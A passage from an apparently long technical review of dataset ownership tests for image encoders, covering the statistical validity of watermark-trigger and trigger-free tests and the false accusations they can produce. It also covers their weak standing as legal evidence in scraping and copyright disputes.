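The formula is the same, but it now ranks the suspect among encoders instead of the real trigger among triggers. The bound holds only if an innocent suspect is exchangeable with the reference encoders, as if the developer had picked one of them at random.

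The owner needs at least 19 reference encoders to reach a p-value of 0.05, and at least 99 to reach 0.01. Existing studies have too few. Dai and colleagues had 12 independent encoders for each trigger, so their lowest possible p-value is 1/13, or 0.077. Xie and colleagues had 18 in their contrastive study, which lowers the minimum to 0.053. One of these 18 reacted more strongly than the exposed SimSiam encoder with VGG16, so the exposed encoder would get a p-value of 2/19, or 0.11, instead of $10^{-19}$.

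*SpectralCanary* uses a single clean image generator as its reference, so under this formula its p-value could never fall below 0.5.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that LiRA, a membership-inference method that uses reference models to estimate how a model behaves with and without the data, performed worse with fewer references. Its AUROC was between 0.12 and 0.81 with a pool of six clean models, and 1.0 in every setting with twelve.

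Training 99 encoders takes little compute for small images, but much more for larger images or models. Each ImageNet training run in the *Data Taggants* experiments took 14 to 16 hours, so 99 runs would take about two months one after another. The 1.4-billion-parameter model in the *Winter Soldier* experiments took 128 GPU-hours to train, so 99 would take nearly 13,000, and commercial models are far larger. The decoy test needs no extra training, only queries to the suspect model.

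Assuming that the reference encoders resemble the suspect is a bigger problem than their cost, because the owner usually doesn't know the suspect's architecture, training method or data. If an innocent suspect was trained on pictures like the owner's and the reference encoders were not, the suspect could easily look guilty, and adding more such encoders would only make the p-value smaller.

Reference encoders are more useful for screening triggers before the release. The owner can train a few, discard any trigger that produces an unusually strong response in them, and draw the real trigger and the decoys from the rest. If the reference encoders differ from the suspect, the screening helps less, but the p-value is still valid.

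## Do tests that plant nothing accuse fewer independent encoders?

In the one direct comparison, they do. Xie and colleagues ran a test that plants nothing on the same kinds of encoder as the CTRL watermark. It cleared all 18 independent encoders, nine of which the CTRL test had accused. Their later test for masked models made no false accusations either. But they tuned the contrastive test separately for each dataset, and their experiments on masked models lack the control most likely to reveal a false accusation. Dai and colleagues describe the contrastive test but compare only watermarks with one another, and no other group seems to have published a replication of either test.

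### The contrastive relationship gap

Because contrastive training pulls together the embeddings of altered copies, an encoder should give steadier embeddings to altered copies of images it trained on than to copies of new ones. Xie and colleagues measure this steadiness in two ways. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two altered copies of one image, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ two altered copies of another:

$$U = \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big), \qquad B = -\big|\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_1), f(y_1)\big) - \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_2), f(y_2)\big)\big|$$

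The unary similarity $U$ is high when the encoder gives both copies of an image nearly the same embedding. The binary similarity $B$ is close to zero when the similarity between two different images hardly changes after cropping and recolouring.

Suppose that two copies of a truck picture the encoder trained on have a similarity of 0.95. The truck's similarity to a frog is 0.30 with one pair of copies and 0.32 with another. Then $U$ is 0.95 and $B$ is −0.02. For new pictures, the same encoder might have a $U$ of 0.90 and a $B$ of −0.08. The differences, 0.05 in $U$ and 0.06 in $B$, make up the encoder's contrastive relationship gap.

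The test works like this:

1. Train a shadow encoder, a reference encoder that has never seen the protected dataset. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with SimCLR.
2. Draw some protected images and some private ones, which are similar pictures that the suspect cannot have trained on.
3. Make two large crops and six small crops of each image, and send them to both encoders.
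4. Calculate $U$ and $B$ for each encoder, comparing large crops with large, small with small, and large with small. Subtract the private images' values from the protected images' values to get the gap.
5. Repeat with new draws for 30 or 50 rounds, then run a paired t-test on whether the suspect's gap is larger than the shadow encoder's.

The t-test is one-sided, so only a gap larger than the shadow encoder's counts against the developer. If the suspect's gap is clearly smaller, the p-value is close to 1.

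No image carries a trigger, so the test avoids the shared pattern that makes clean encoders fail the CTRL test. The test is also affordable. With Xie and colleagues' settings, it takes about 92,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 26,000 for ImageNet, which would cost about $140 and $40 at the commercial price quoted earlier.

### Results on contrastive encoders

Xie and colleagues built ten types of encoder from five training methods: SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam, MoCo v3 and DINO. They trained each type on the four kinds of data described in the first section, which gave 20 exposed and 20 independent encoders for each protected dataset.

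They compared their test with two older ones. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues introduced DI4SSL in *Dataset Inference for Self-supervised Models* (2022). DI4SSL fits a statistical model to an encoder's embeddings and checks whether that model assigns higher probability to the owner's training images than to test images. EncoderMI relies on the same steadiness as the unary similarity. Xie and colleagues adapted it to test whole datasets by comparing the suspect's similarities with a shadow encoder's.

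| Test | Sensitivity, CIFAR-10 | Specificity, CIFAR-10 | Sensitivity, ImageNette | Specificity, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive relationship gap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DI4SSL | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| EncoderMI, adapted | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

DI4SSL makes no false accusations here, but only because it rarely accuses any encoder. It detected 4 of the 20 exposed encoders on CIFAR-10. EncoderMI accused every CIFAR-10 encoder except those trained with DINO, whether or not it was exposed, probably because some encoders are steadier than the shadow encoder on all images, including new ones. The contrastive relationship gap corrects for this by subtracting each encoder's response to private images.

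On CIFAR-10, the new test's p-values were between $10^{-20}$ and 0.03 for exposed encoders and between 0.24 and 0.99 for independent ones. Ten of the independent encoders were trained on the other half of CIFAR-10, the hardest case to clear and one the watermark studies left out.

The ImageNette results are harder to check because Xie and colleagues repeat the CIFAR-10 p-values in the ImageNette tables, including in the conference version of *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pretrained Models* (2025). Those p-values would give EncoderMI a sensitivity of 0.8 on ImageNette, not the 0.15 in the summary, so the summary must come from unprinted results.

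In the comparison with CTRL, the new test detected all six exposed encoders, and its lowest p-value for an independent encoder was 0.16. The CTRL test falsely accused nine independent encoders that the new test cleared. If both tests were equally prone to false accusations, the chance that CTRL made all nine errors would be 1 in 512. The new test's false accusation rate is less certain. It cleared all 18 independent encoders, but that result is consistent with a rate of up to 15%.

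Xie and colleagues also used only 0.1% of ImageNet's images to test ten ready-made encoders that other researchers had trained on the dataset. Their test gave p-values of about $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-4}$ for all ten, while DI4SSL detected none and EncoderMI detected two. Because all ten had been trained on ImageNet, this experiment does not measure false accusations, and neither do their experiments on encoders that a developer had fine-tuned or trained with added noise for privacy.

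### Setting the weight *a*

When the protected images score higher than the private ones, the formula for the gap multiplies the difference by a weight, $a$. It leaves negative differences unchanged. Xie and colleagues set $a$ to 10,000 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for ImageNette and 1 for ImageNet. For fine-tuned encoders, they raised it to 5.

They explain that a larger $a$ makes the gap larger. But a t-test divides the average difference by the scatter, so multiplying every difference by the same number doesn't change the result. The weight $a$ matters only when some differences are positive and others negative. When $a$ is very large, the negative ones have almost no effect on the test.

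In an invented example with 30 rounds and one gap per round, the shadow encoder's gap is always 0.001. An independent suspect's gap is 0.03 in half of the rounds and −0.05 in the other half. An exposed suspect's gap is 0.05 in half of the rounds and −0.01 in the other half.

| Weight $a$ | p-value, independent suspect | p-value, exposed suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Above 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
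| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

From the same measurements, the test accuses both suspects, only the exposed one, or neither, depending on the weight $a$. At the largest weight, the independent encoder looks exposed because its results vary a lot from round to round, even though its average gap is below zero.

This did not happen with Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 encoders, but they do not report how those encoders would have scored with another weight. They tried weights from 0.0001 to 10,000 only on exposed encoders. They found that the best weight depends on the protected dataset and the shadow encoder's data, and they say owners need to choose it "based on [their] actual situation", without giving a procedure. An owner could tune $a$ on encoders whose training history is known, but would then need to measure the error rate on different encoders.

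### One shadow encoder for every suspect

The t-test compares the suspect with a single shadow encoder. Extra rounds make this comparison more precise, as extra test pictures do in the CTRL test, but they cannot show how much independent encoders differ from one another.

Xie and colleagues' results show that independent encoders differ. On CIFAR-10, the VGG16 encoders that SimSiam trained on SVHN and on the other half of CIFAR-10 both had a p-value of 0.99, so their gaps were clearly smaller than the shadow encoder's. Swapping the suspect and shadow encoders changes the p-value to one minus its old value, or 0.01. An owner who had happened to use one of these VGG16 encoders as the shadow would therefore have accused the developer of the original shadow encoder, which was trained on CIFAR-100 and never on CIFAR-10.

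The choice of shadow encoder also has a large effect on the p-values of exposed encoders. For a BYOL encoder trained on ImageNette, the p-value rose from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-3}$ when Xie and colleagues changed only the shadow encoder's learning rate. They present this as evidence that the test is robust, since it still detected the exposed encoder. But a shift that large could also matter for an independent encoder near the cutoff, and they did not repeat the experiment with independent encoders.

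A cautious owner could instead rank the suspect's gap among those of many shadow encoders, using the formula from the previous section.

### A test for masked models

The contrastive test fails on masked autoencoders, which are not trained to match two copies of an image. Xie and colleagues tried it on two that were trained on ImageNet, and it missed both, with p-values of 0.75 and 0.44 even after they added random masking to the test.

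For masked models, Xie and colleagues designed a test called DOV4MM, which looks at how easily a small network can fill in missing parts of an embedding. A masked model trains by predicting hidden patches, so the missing parts should be easier to rebuild for images it trained on. The owner tests this as follows:

1. Set aside 20,000 protected images and hide 75% of each one's patches at random.
2. Send the full and the masked versions to the suspect. Train a decoder, a small network, to turn the embedding of the masked version into that of the full image.
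3. Use the decoder on protected images that it did not train on and on private images, and measure the error at the hidden positions.
4. Repeat with 30 samples of 1,024 images from each group, and run a t-test on whether the private images have larger errors.

If $e$ is the embedding of the full image, $e_t$ that of the masked one and $g$ the decoder, the error for one image is

$$R = \frac{\big\|\,(g(e_t) - e)\odot h\,\big\|^2}{\text{number of hidden entries}}$$

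where $h$ is 1 at the hidden positions and 0 elsewhere. The decoder has never trained on either group, so an exposed suspect should have smaller errors on the protected images.

The test needs a separate embedding for each patch, so an owner could not run this version on commercial services like those described in the first section, which return one list of numbers for the whole image. But Xie and colleagues adapted it to fine-tuned classifiers by rebuilding the classifier's whole output, and it still detected exposure.

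| Suspect's training data | Exposed cases flagged | p-values, exposed | Independent cases flagged | p-values, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-50 | 6 of 6 | $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 0 of 18 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| ImageNet-100 | 6 of 6 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 0 of 18 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| ImageNet-1K | 14 of 14 | $10^{-6}$ to 0.03 | 0 of 42 | 0.72 to 0.99 |
| WikiText-103 subsets (text) | 12 of 12 | $10^{-34}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 0 of 24 | 0.08 to 0.99 |

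The baselines did much worse on ImageNet-50 and ImageNet-100. DI4SSL accused no encoders, exposed or independent. PartCrop, a membership-inference test, compares how strongly an encoder responds to cropped parts of objects in training and test images. According to the detailed p-values, it missed every exposed encoder and accused independent ones in 3 of 18 cases on ImageNet-50 and 4 of 18 on ImageNet-100.

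### The missing control for masked models

For the independent cases in these experiments, Xie and colleagues kept the same suspect encoder and changed the protected dataset to Food101, COCO or Places365, as with the CTRL baseline. They never ran the ImageNet test on an encoder trained on other data.

Private pictures may be harder for any model to rebuild than protected ones, perhaps because the owner collected them differently. The test has no shadow encoder, so it would treat this difference as evidence of exposure.

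The independent p-values suggest that such differences exist. If the suspect is innocent and the two groups of pictures are similar, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. But 40 of the 42 independent p-values in the ImageNet-1K experiment are above 0.9, so the private pictures were consistently easier to rebuild than the protected ones. This difference protected the developer from accusation. If the protected pictures in a dataset were easier to rebuild, the test would accuse nearly every developer, and ImageNet could be such a dataset. The text experiments look better, because their 24 independent p-values are spread much more evenly.

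The independent datasets are also easy cases, since food pictures look little like most of ImageNet. Xie and colleagues included the harder case of similar data with no overlap in their contrastive study. They could have done so here by protecting a second ImageNet subset with none of the same images.

### Which t-test did they run?

Xie and colleagues describe a paired t-test in the text, but the code listed in their supplement calls a function for unpaired samples. The difference matters for an earlier step. Before running the test, they subtract the decoder's error on its own training images from both groups' errors, and they present this "relative" difficulty as essential. In a paired test the subtraction cancels out:

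$$(R_{\text{private}} - R_{\text{decoder}}) - (R_{\text{protected}} - R_{\text{decoder}}) = R_{\text{private}} - R_{\text{protected}}$$

The p-value should therefore be the same with or without the subtraction. In an unpaired test, the subtraction adds noise to both groups, which would normally make the p-value larger. Yet Xie and colleagues report that an encoder trained with SimMIM, a masked-modelling method, had a p-value of 0.03 with the subtraction and above 0.05 without it. Neither test would normally give this result, which may come from different random samples.

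Both versions treat the 30 samples as independent, although they overlap. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the private set for ImageNet-50 probably has about 2,500 images. Thirty samples of 1,024 use each image about 12 times. The test therefore gives a precise comparison between those 2,500 images and the protected ones, but largely fails to account for the chance that another 2,500 would have given a different result.

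If both groups are equally hard on average for an innocent suspect, the true chance variation between them is about three times what the paired test assumes. We estimate that the test would then accuse this suspect about 29% of the time instead of 5%, and that the unpaired version would do so about 21% of the time. With the 50,000 validation images of the full ImageNet, the paired test's rate falls to about 7%, so the problem mainly affects owners with few private images.

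It also weakens some of the detections. The iBOT encoder with the base design had a p-value of $10^{-4}$ on ImageNet-50, but an innocent encoder would get a p-value that low about 8% of the time under the same assumptions.

### False positives in dataset inference

Other researchers have found this kind of failure in dataset inference, an older test for classifiers. The test measures how much random noise it takes to change a classifier's answer for an image, which roughly indicates how far the image lies from the classifier's decision boundary. The owner trains a small model to recognise the pattern typical of images that a classifier trained on, then applies that model to the suspect.

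The original evaluation cleared an independent classifier, but the researchers had trained that classifier on the same public images that they used to train the recognising model. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, used a fairer control. They split the CIFAR-10 training images at random, gave one half to the owner and trained an independent classifier on the other. They did the same with CIFAR-100, and tested each suspect with ten of the owner's images:

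| Classifier trained on | Correct finding | p-value, CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's half | Exposed | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-30}$ |
| The other half | Independent | $10^{-8}$ | 0.01 |
| The public test images | Independent | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The test accused the classifier trained on the other half in both cases, and using more of the owner's images strengthened the false accusation. Szyller and colleagues tried training the recognising model on more varied data and making it larger, but the CIFAR-10 p-values were still $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-7}$.

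They also derived a lower limit on the false accusation rate for a simple linear classifier. If the owner uses $k$ of $m$ training images and each image has $D$ dimensions of pure noise, the rate is at least

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $D = 10$ and $m = 50{,}000$, this is 49% for ten images and still 31% for 10,000. The calculation assumes a weak signal and a lot of noise, so it shows that the problem can occur but does not give a rate for real classifiers.

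For more complex networks, two classifiers trained on data from the same source provably have similar expected margins for any image. This makes an independent classifier hard to tell from an exposed one, so a test could just as easily clear both as accuse both. In the experiments, dataset inference accuses both.

The result does not carry over directly to encoders. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, DI4SSL, which extends dataset inference to encoders, flagged none of the ten encoders trained on the other half of CIFAR-10, and neither did the contrastive relationship gap. This is the best evidence that the newer contrastive test is an improvement. DOV4MM has not been tested with the same control.

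Szyller and colleagues also found that a developer can hide exposure from dataset inference by training the classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. This raised the p-values of exposed classifiers to 0.15 and 0.43, but lowered their accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points. Xie and colleagues tried a comparable attack on DOV4MM, training the encoder to make seen and unseen images equally hard to rebuild, and report that the test still worked.

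### Where the private images come from

Tests that plant nothing can work on datasets that are already public, but both of Xie and colleagues' tests also need similar images that the suspect has never trained on. Xie and colleagues used each dataset's official test set "for convenience", although anyone can download those images too. If a developer also trained on the test set, the training and test images would give similar results, and the owner would probably not detect that the developer had used the dataset.

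An owner could take new photographs, but these might differ from the published ones in the camera, the lighting or the choice of objects. In the contrastive test, the shadow encoder should show some of the same difference, which partly corrects for it. DOV4MM has no such correction, although an owner could add one by running the test on a few encoders trained on other data.

An owner who has not yet released the dataset could do better by using the random draw from the previous section. They could hold back a randomly chosen tenth of the images, publish the rest, and later score every image by how steady the suspect's embeddings of it are. The owner would then compare the real split with 999 random reshuffles of the same images. For an innocent encoder, the real split is no more likely than any reshuffle to put the steadiest images in the published group, so the p-value would be valid without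 a shadow encoder or a weight to tune. The reshuffles would need no extra queries because they reuse the same scores. Nobody has tested this on encoders, and it cannot help the owners of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, who released their images years ago.

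## How much does a positive result prove against a particular developer?

A positive result can be strong evidence that a developer trained on the watermarked images, but only if false positives are rare and the owner already had some reason to suspect that developer. Even then, it does not show that the developer broke the licence, because copies of a public dataset can reach people who never agreed to its terms.

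### Screening 200 encoders

Suppose an owner tests 200 commercial encoders, ten of which were trained on the watermarked dataset, and the test detects all ten. If its specificity is 0.5, as Xie and colleagues found for the CTRL test on contrastive encoders, it also flags 95 of the 190 encoders that were not trained on the dataset. Only about one in ten of the owner's 105 positive results is then correct.

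In general, if a share $\pi$ of the tested encoders is exposed and the test has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the share of positive results that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

The table gives this share for a test that catches every exposed encoder:

| Specificity | 1 of 200 exposed | 10 of 200 exposed | 100 of 200 exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 10% | 67% |
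| 0.95 | 9% | 51% | 95% |
| 0.999 | 83% | 98% | 99.9% |

The left-hand column is probably close to the situation of an owner who tests every encoder on the market. The columns further right may better describe an owner who tests a single developer because its name is in the download records or its documentation mentions the dataset. With a specificity of 0.95, that difference alone changes a positive result from probably wrong to probably right.

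Nobody has shown by experiment that an encoder test has a specificity of 0.999. To be 95% confident of that, researchers would have to test about 3,000 independent encoders, far more than any existing study used, and get no false accusations. Choosing the trigger at random can limit false accusations without those experiments.

A second trigger, drawn independently and planted before release, helps much more than testing a flagged encoder on more pictures. If the owner uses a valid test with a cutoff of 0.05 for each trigger and accuses only when both tests are positive, an innocent encoder has at most a 0.25% chance of being accused. At that rate, 190 innocent encoders would produce about half a false accusation on average, so about 95% of the accusations would be right instead of 51%. This assumes that the ten exposed encoders learned both triggers.

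### Why p = 0.001 does not mean a 99.9% chance of guilt

Even when a test is valid, its p-value is not the chance that the encoder is innocent. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

If their results are independent, there is about a 17% chance that at least one of the 190 innocent encoders in the example gets a p-value of 0.001 or lower. Among 10,000 innocent encoders, about ten would. If nobody had trained on the dataset, every such result would be a false accusation.

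A p-value that barely meets the cutoff can be evidence of innocence. In the rank test described earlier, the real trigger is ranked against 999 decoys. Suppose that 90% of exposed encoders learn the trigger well enough to rank it first, and the other 10% learn nothing, so every rank is equally likely for them. Rank 50 gives a p-value of 0.05, which is low enough for an accusation. But an innocent encoder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing exactly that rank, ten times the 1 in 10,000 chance for an exposed one. An exposed encoder is about 900 times as likely as an innocent one to rank the trigger first.

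### Three claims that owners can confuse

An owner might use a positive result to support any of three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

| Claim | What the owner has to rule out | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder reacts to the trigger | Chance in the choice of test pictures | More test pictures |
| The encoder trained on images carrying the trigger | Encoders trained on other data react in the same way | Decoy triggers, or many independent encoders |
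| The developer broke the licence | The developer had permission, or never agreed to the terms | Contracts, download logs and training records |

Researchers sometimes treat a detected watermark as evidence of misuse as well as origin. Du and colleagues write that detecting a watermark "provides concrete evidence of the dataset's origin and misuse". It can be evidence of origin, but misuse depends on facts that nobody can learn by sending images to an encoder. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a survey of ways to trace and authenticate images, separates the two questions better. It treats technical evidence as a link between an output and a protected resource, and leaves the dispute to legal and platform processes that consider consent and the circumstances of use.

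### Reposted, scraped and bundled copies

The trigger is part of the picture, so it is copied along with it. A student might repost a research-only collection without its licence, a crawler might pick up the pictures from a web page, or someone might merge the collection into a larger one and release the result under looser terms. A developer who trains on any of these copies ends up with an exposed encoder, and the owner's test can't distinguish it from the encoder of a developer who downloaded the original and ignored the licence.

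The developer may not have handled the pictures. A university could train an encoder on the collection for research, as the licence allows, and publish the encoder. If a company adapts that encoder for a product, the watermark may well survive, as BLTO's and Noisy Alignment's did in Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

An owner who makes users register could plant a different trigger in each user's copy. A positive result would then point to the copy that leaked, though not to the person who trained on it. The owner would also have to test many triggers on each suspect encoder. With 50 users and a p-value cutoff of 0.001 for each trigger, an encoder that wasn't trained on the data would have up to a 5% chance of testing positive for at least one.

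Whether getting the data indirectly excuses the developer depends on the legal claim. A licence is usually a contract, which binds the people who agreed to it, but copyright also covers people who got the material from someone else. Stradling's *Training AI Models?*, a law firm's guide, describes a case in which the legal research company Ross argued that it had not used Westlaw's case summaries directly, because a vendor had turned them into the memos that Ross trained on. The court rejected that argument.

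Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) against the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping services cites a planted post, which it describes as the digital equivalent of marked bills. Reddit says the post confirmed that Perplexity was using Reddit data scraped from Google's search results. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports Perplexity's answer that merely buying scraped data does not make it liable.

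The court let most of the case proceed. One reason, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), was that Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity ran the queries itself. The summary discusses at length who got around Google's barriers and how, but does not mention the planted post. A mark can show where data came from without settling the main legal questions.

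### How an accused developer could discredit the test

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how a developer could undermine an auditor in front of a judge. The auditor uses membership inference to list images that the model supposedly trained on, and shows that the test rarely gives false alarms. The developer then produces similar images that everyone agrees the model never trained on, for example because they are newer than the model. If the test flags many of these too, the judge dismisses the case.

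Rezaei and Liu tried this on small image classifiers. They found look-alikes by searching a larger public collection, generating new images, or altering other images until the classifier represented them almost identically to the listed ones. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, a membership test wrongly flagged about 0.003% of the auditor's own comparison images, but roughly 5% of the look-alikes from the public collection. With LiRA, another membership test, the rates were 0.034% and about 1.1%. They conclude that these tests detect which kinds of image a model has memorised, but cannot reliably identify the exact images it trained on.

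They also compare the problem with firearms evidence. The false positive rate was 0.02% in studies where the gun that fired the ammunition was always among the examiners' options, but 1.5% in a study where the gun could be missing. If researchers try a test only under convenient conditions, it can look much more reliable than it will be in a real dispute.

The argument applies directly to ownership tests that use no planted trigger, and in a different form to those that do. Look-alike pictures would not discredit a trigger test, because the owner expects an exposed encoder to react to the trigger on pictures it has never seen. But the developer could run the owner's test on encoders that other people released before the dataset existed. If the test flags half of them, as in Xie and colleagues' contrastive study, a positive result is very weak evidence. The developer could also add ripples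 that nobody planted and show that the encoder reacts to those just as strongly.

A rank test already uses the unplanted ripples as decoys, so the developer's best reply is to show that clean encoders tend to rank the owner's trigger near the top, which can happen with an unlucky draw. A judge should ask how many clean encoders the developer tried. A developer who tests 100 of them at a cutoff of 0.05 and presents only the five that the test flagged has shown nothing, because a valid test would flag about that many by chance.

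### Why the owner should date the trigger before release

The p-value is valid only if the owner chose the trigger before the developer trained the model, and nobody else can check this without a dated record. About 20 of the 19,900 ripples in the earlier proposal's family would have a p-value of 0.001 or lower on an encoder trained on other data. A dishonest claimant could search for one of those after the encoder came out, add it to a new copy of the dataset and say that it had been there all along.

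Honest owners also need a record of when they created the watermark, because researchers have shown that an accused developer can use a counterfeit trigger to cast doubt on an owner's claim. *Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that most owners distribute their datasets through a simple link and have no lasting record of that date. It recommends registering a hash of the trigger before release, either with a trusted timestamping service or on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. A person who extracts the trigger from the published images can only register it later.

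Besides the details in the earlier proposal, the record should include the cutoff and a hash of the released files. The hash lets the owner show that the published dataset contained the trigger.

A timestamp alone doesn't stop a dishonest owner from secretly registering 1,000 triggers and later revealing only the one that fits the suspect. A public register that lists each hash next to the name of its dataset would expose this, because a dataset with 1,000 entries would look suspicious.

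A date also cannot show how the developer got the images. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that results from current tests are not enough on their own to settle copyright disputes.

### Evidence in court

No court seems to have ruled yet on evidence from a trigger planted in training data. The closest cases involve marks that someone could read directly in the copied text.

The lyrics site Genius suspected that Google was copying its transcriptions. It replaced the apostrophes in its lyrics with a particular sequence of straight and curly ones, according to The Next Web's *Genius loses lyric-scraping lawsuit against Google* (2020). According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Does That Song Go Again?*, Genius concluded that LyricFind had scraped its site and licensed the lyrics to Google, and sued both companies.

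Genius lost its case against Google regardless of what its watermark showed. It did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so it relied mainly on its terms of service, and the courts held that federal copyright law overrode those claims. Loeb & Loeb's *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC* (2022) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal. An organisation like ImageNet, which holds no copyright in its photographs, could face the same obstacle in the United States even if a watermark proved that a developer had trained on them.

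Other judges may be more receptive to contract claims. In September 2026, a federal judge found that Reddit's user agreement bound the AI company Anthropic, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. That ruling concerned which court should hear the case, and the evidence it cited was some 100,000 alleged visits by Anthropic's bots. Such access records show who took the data, which a watermark can't.

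If an owner brought a watermark test to a US federal court, the judge would consider whether the method is testable, peer reviewed and generally accepted in the field, whether it has a known error rate, and whether standards govern its use. These are the Daubert factors, named after the Supreme Court case that set them out. The similarity test for encoders is testable, but its measured false accusations would count heavily against it. A rank test with a dated, randomly drawn trigger would do much better on error rates, though it still lacks agreed standards and general acceptance.

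Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, applied the Daubert factors to three watermarks for AI-written text. Even on untampered text, the detectors missed 70% to 83% of marked passages, and none of the methods satisfied more than two of the five factors. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about a combined verdict from three image watermarks, but it counts its own submission for publication as meeting the peer review factor, which is a weak argument. Both works study marks in what an AI system produces, so we can infer little from their error rates about triggers in training data.

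Zhang and colleagues note that people who sue AI developers over training data usually offer more direct evidence by showing that the model reproduces their text or images. An encoder returns only numbers, so a dataset owner cannot show a judge this kind of evidence.

Records could fill part of that gap. Leshchenko (2026), in *What Recent Dataset Suits Signal For AI Training Litigation*, sees plaintiffs turning towards where a training collection came from and what documents exist to prove it. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says companies need to be able to show where third-party datasets came from and how they vetted them. A positive watermark test could help an owner persuade a court to order the developer to hand over those records, which would show whether the images came from the owner's site, a reposted copy or a larger collection. Rezaei and Liu similarly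 recommend using membership inference to find further evidence, not as the equivalent of a DNA match.
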